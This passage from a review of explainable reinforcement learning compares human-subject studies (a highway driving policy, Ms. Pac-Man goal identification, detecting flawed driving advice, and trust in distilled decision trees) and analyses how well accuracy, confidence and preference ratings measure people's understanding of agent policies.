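|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicts the agent's next action or actions | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long episodes |
| Goal | Picks the agent's goal from a list | Requires several agents trained on different rewards |
| Sub-goal | Predicts what the agent will try to do next | Has no agreed definition of the right answer |
| Counterfactual | Finds a change in the situation that would change the action | Makes the smallest such change expensive to compute |
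| Joint task | Completes a task together with an agent | Can go well without any explanation |

A small game illustrates the tests. An agent controls a soldier, and skeletons threaten a villager. In the next-action test, a participant might have to predict that the soldier will move north. In the goal test, they would choose whether the agent is trying to protect the villager, kill skeletons or die as soon as possible. In the counterfactual test, they might work out that the soldier would attack the nearest skeleton if the villager stood three tiles closer.

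All these results need to be compared with guessing. If an agent moves right in 80% of states, a participant who always answers "right" will score 80% without looking at the policy. It also matters whether an explanation changes people's behaviour for the better. Gyevnar and Towers call an explanation actionable if it can affect what people do, but an explanation that persuades them to accept bad advice would also meet that definition.

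Researchers can also ask people to describe the policy in their own words, as Rozenblit and Keil did with devices. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 people with no training in AI spent two hours studying an agent that played a strategy game, then described how it made decisions. A written description is harder to get right by luck than a multiple-choice question, but someone has to judge it. The introduction to such a study can also influence what people write. These participants were told that saliency maps are "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", although the network has no gaze.

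### One driving policy in four formats

The clearest evidence for decision trees comes from Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*. They recruited 231 people through a crowdsourcing site to predict the behaviour of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Each participant watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, such as "move right and speed up". Afterwards, they answered the same four questions with an explanation of the car's policy in front of them.

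Each participant saw the same rules in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text generated from the tree, a modified text with simpler wording and indentation, or a program made of if-else statements. The study could therefore isolate the effect of the format. No group answered the questions twice without an explanation, so part of the improvement on the second attempt may have come from practice.

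Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, from 0.2 for "not confident at all" to 1 for "extremely confident". Tambwekar and Gombolay combined accuracy and confidence in the score

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i},$$

where $c$ is the confidence in answer $i$, $\delta$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $a$ and $b$ stand for after and before the explanation. Suppose someone starts with two right and two wrong answers, all at confidence 0.6. The second sum is zero. If they then get three right and one wrong at confidence 0.8, the first sum is 1.6, and so is the score. They could also score 0.8 without changing any answers, by lowering their confidence in the two wrong ones to 0.2. The score therefore rewards people for knowing when they are wrong as well as for being right.

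These are the main differences between the formats:

| Measure | Comparison | Estimated difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with the explanation | tree above modified text | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| Correct answers with the explanation | tree above basic text | 1.14 | 0.35 |
| Score | tree above modified text | 2.52 | 0.56 |
| Score | program above modified text | 1.41 | 0.56 |
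| Perceived usefulness | modified text above tree | 29.1 (transformed scale) | 12.5 |
| Perceived usefulness | modified text above program | 47.6 (transformed scale) | 12.5 |

An advantage of more than one correct answer is large on a four-question test. The usefulness figures are harder to interpret because Tambwekar and Gombolay transformed the ratings before analysing them, so a difference of 29.1 does not mean 29 points on the questionnaire.

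The study's main finding is that people preferred text but made better predictions with the tree. They rated only the modified text above the tree, and only on perceived usefulness. Participants rated the tree and both texts as easier to use than the program, and the study reported no difference in ease of use between the tree and the texts. The format had no significant effect on trust.

As programming experience increased, the text formats did worse relative to the tree and the program, both in prediction scores and in several of the ratings. Tambwekar and Gombolay also write that people with little experience had better relative scores with the modified text than with the tree, and give an estimate of −2.16. This estimate more likely describes how the tree's advantage changed with experience, since it can hardly mean that these people predicted better with text. Only 46 of the 231 participants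 reported any experience with computer science. If the other 185 had done about two points better with text, the tree would have needed a lead of more than 20 points among the 46 to reach its overall advantage of 2.5, but the largest gap the scale allows is 16.

Participants' comments fit this pattern. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, quotes one participant who found the program "functionally useless" for the task. Another said the tree had helped them focus on the other car that mattered most to the decision.

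Tambwekar and Gombolay chose this tree from 200 driving policies that people, not a learning algorithm, had written. It apparently comes from the collection that Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) describe in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, for which crowdworkers filled in a blank tree from a limited list of conditions. The tree had a depth of three, so it had at most seven tests and eight leaves. People may find conditions that another person chose much easier to follow than the thresholds and feature combinations that training produces. The result is therefore stronger evidence for small trees with familiar conditions than for a pruned tree with 32 leaves.

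### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its goal was to lose a life as soon as possible. In each question, a participant saw a game screen and an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose the agent's goal from the four. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

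The 100 participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training;
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards that the agent expected over the next 40 steps;
- a sentence that stated the agent's next action;
- a saliency map made with SARFA, one of the methods that Huber and colleagues tested.

The third and fourth columns in this table combine the answers that participants marked "confident" or "very confident":

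| Explanation | Accuracy | Confident answers | Accuracy of confident answers | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The 34.9% for reward forecasts comes largely from one goal. Participants identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, and averaged about 30% on the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from a minus sign in the forecast alone, without learning anything about how it chose its actions.

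With the next-action sentences, one goal also stood out: accuracy was 46.5% for the agent that tried to survive. But participants chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, including about a third of the cases where it was wrong, so part of this apparent success came from a general tendency to choose it. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than die.

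Accuracy with saliency maps was below the 25% expected from guessing, but not by enough to show that the maps misled people overall. Participants gave 91 correct answers out of 400, and guessing would produce 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. The results for individual participants also look like guessing. Of the 100 participants, 67 got at least one of their four questions right and five got three or four right, while guessing would produce about 68 and five.

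Towers and colleagues nevertheless found a pattern in the errors. When participants saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, they most often took the agent whose goal was to lose a life for one whose goal was to eat dots. This could happen if the objects people associate with a goal differ from those the network relies on. A bright region around some dots might suggest that the agent's goal is to eat them, when the network was responding to something else about that part of the maze.

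The similar videos were the only explanation to do clearly better than chance for all four goals, but many participants still chose the wrong goal. Participants identified the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the agent that ate dots only 40.5% of the time, and they mistook the dot-eating agent for the energy-pill agent slightly more often than they identified it correctly. Unlike the other explanations, the videos show the agent's behaviour over several seconds, so a viewer can infer the goal by watching, without knowing which features led to each action. The study had no group that watched ordinary gameplay, so it did not test whether selecting similar situations helped.

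Participants' ratings were a poor guide to these differences in accuracy. They rated their understanding almost equally for the next-action sentences and the similar videos, although they were right nearly twice as often with the videos. They rated the reward forecasts lowest for ease and understanding, but their answers with the forecasts were the second most accurate. Confidence in individual answers was a slightly better guide, but only for the videos. With the next-action sentences, people who were "very confident" were right 20.8% of the time.

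This is more striking because participants gave their ratings after trying to use each explanation. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, trying to explain a device made people more modest about how well they understood it. Multiple-choice questions may not have that effect, because people can always pick an answer without having to write out the step they are missing.

Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants said the survey or the explanations confused them, that there were no attention checks after the introduction, and that the agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly. Careless answers might lower all the scores, but they could not easily account for the same people being right 53% of the time with one explanation and 22.5% with another.

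### Noticing bad advice

Another objective test is whether an explanation helps people notice a mistake. In Silva, Schrum and colleagues' *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At every junction, a digital assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, an image with highlighted regions, or a decision tree with a highlighted path. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations contained an irrelevant feature, such as the weather. Participants learned beforehand how to recognise these flawed explanations.

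In the first study, 30 people used all three formats. They ranked sentences highest, highlighted images second and trees last. They accepted significantly less bad advice with sentences than with highlighted images, and they took longest with trees. But they made fewer mistakes in a row with trees than with either other format, perhaps because a tree made it easier to work out what had gone wrong at the last junction. They did not perform noticeably better with the format they liked best.

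These results are less favourable to trees than those of the highway study, but the tasks were different. On the highway, the tree contained the whole policy, and participants used it to work out what the car would do. In the city, participants already had a suggestion and had to find a suspicious item in the reason for it, which is quick when the reason is a short sentence. Silva and colleagues also wrote all the explanations by hand and planted the flaws. A policy with a real fault does not come with a label such as "weather", and the false reasons in its tree may look sensible, as the opponent's paddle did in Pong.

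A second study, with 60 people, compared ways of choosing a format for each person. One version of the assistant followed the person's stated preferences. When a balanced version predicted that the person was about to make a wrong turn, it gave more weight to the formats that had led to fewer errors. With the version that followed preferences, people accepted significantly more bad advice and took longer routes. They gave it more positive feedback during the drive but appeared to rate it lower afterwards. So even when a rating is used only to measure what people want, it can depend on when researchers ask for it. The study detected no difference in performance between the balanced version and giving everyone sentences.

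### What a trust rating can show

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER, a 2025 method for turning a network's policy into a simpler model. Qian and Zhao tested one of the resulting decision trees on 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. The participants saw states from Ms. Pac-Man and worked out which action the tree would choose. After four trials, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. *ReShap* uses the same design with 50 people.

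Both trees use 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and Qian and Zhao acknowledge that these features have no explicit meaning. In one of their examples, feature 12 is 8,493.874, which is below the threshold of 14,173.283, so the reader goes left. Features 4 and 2 are also below their thresholds, and the path ends at action 7. Someone could follow this path correctly without knowing that the game contains ghosts. High accuracy would therefore show that people can compare numbers and follow branches, which is Lipton's simulatability in its narrowest form, but not that they could say why the agent moved or what it would do if a ghost came closer.

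Qian and Zhao claim that their approach substantially improves human understanding. Their comprehension task includes only one tree, with no second format or group without an explanation for comparison, so it cannot measure an improvement. They list the single game and single policy among their limitations.

Another problem with the trust rating is that more trust is not always better. The top rating means that a person would fully rely on the model's decisions, which would be the worst result if the policy were faulty. With one tree, a high average could come from understanding, from the diagram's orderly look, or from a general liking for decision trees. A study could make the rating informative by showing people several trees, some sound and some faulty, and checking whether they trust the sound ones more.

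The descriptions of both studies also include a task in which people compare clips of the network and the tree playing the game. Ratings based on clips may mostly reflect how well each one plays. For example, half of the conditions in the highway study used an introductory video that ended in a crash, and the other half used one in which the same policy drove the car to the finish. People who had seen the successful drive had a significantly better attitude towards the "explainable agent", but their prediction scores were no better.

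Trust in a tree copied from a network also doesn't necessarily carry over to the network. In the game RoadRunner, one of Qian and Zhao's trees chose the same action as its network in only 54.7% of states.

### Crowdworkers, short tasks and single actions

Most participants in these studies were not the people who would debug a policy. A developer knows what a reward function is, has seen agents fail before, and may get more out of a technical display. The highway study gives this objection some support, since the tree and the program did better relative to text as participants' programming experience increased. But in the Ms. Pac-Man study, prior knowledge of AI and of the game, age, gender and education together accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy. The objection is also weaker when an explanation is meant for passengers in a self-driving car, who are more like crowdworkers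 than developers. If a method is meant for developers, researchers need to test it on developers, and poor results from other people are not evidence that developers would succeed.

The tasks were also much shorter than real debugging. Half of the participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study finished the survey, including 16 questions about goals, in just over 14 minutes. A developer can spend days on a fault, replaying episodes and changing the environment to see what happens. A saliency map that doesn't help a crowdworker identify a goal may still give a developer an idea to test, as happened when a map of a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent led researchers to check its rewards. Tambwekar and Gombolay add that people's preferences might change with longer use, and that nothing was at stake for participants who watched a simulated car.

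An agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions in an episode, and Gyevnar and Towers point out that someone who can predict each one from an explanation might still not grasp what the agent is doing overall. The goal test was designed to address this, but someone who knows that an agent's goal is to eat dots cannot necessarily say which way it will turn at the next junction, or what it will do when a ghost blocks the path. The highway study falls somewhere between the two approaches because its questions covered short sequences of actions.

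None of these studies asked people to predict what a policy would do in a changed environment, although such changes revealed the faults in Pong and DistShift. A next-action test could include such cases with little extra work. For instance, participants could read the first DistShift tree and then draw the agent's route in a room where the goal has moved. People who only had the impression that the agent reaches the goal would draw a different route from those who understood the wall-following rule.

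### Reasons to keep asking people

Ratings are still useful when they agree poorly with accuracy, because people tend not to use an explanation they dislike, and an accurate explanation has no effect if nobody reads it. One participant in the highway study, for example, preferred to go by the video rather than work through the detailed text. Ratings and comments can also show why an explanation failed. Participants found the reward forecasts difficult, and Towers and colleagues think this may be because the forecasts assume some knowledge of how rewards work. That suggests rewriting the descriptions before abandoning the method. Gyevnar and Towers also want objective tests to complement subjective ratings, not replace them.

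Confidence ratings also show whether people know when they have misunderstood, which an objective test alone cannot. Two groups could both be right half the time, one sure of every answer and the other sure only of its correct ones. The second group would be much safer to put in charge of an agent, because its members would know when to ask for help. To detect the difference, researchers must collect a confidence rating with each answer and report accuracy separately for each level of confidence, as Towers and colleagues did.

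By that standard, the similar videos were the most useful of the four explanations in Ms. Pac-Man. Accuracy rose steadily from 31% when people were unconfident to 60% when they were very confident, excluding five answers at the lowest level of confidence. A developer who felt unsure after watching such a video would have good reason to run another test. With saliency maps, accuracy was 17.5% when people were unconfident and 23.9% when they were confident, so a developer would need to check a confident reading just as much as an unconfident one.
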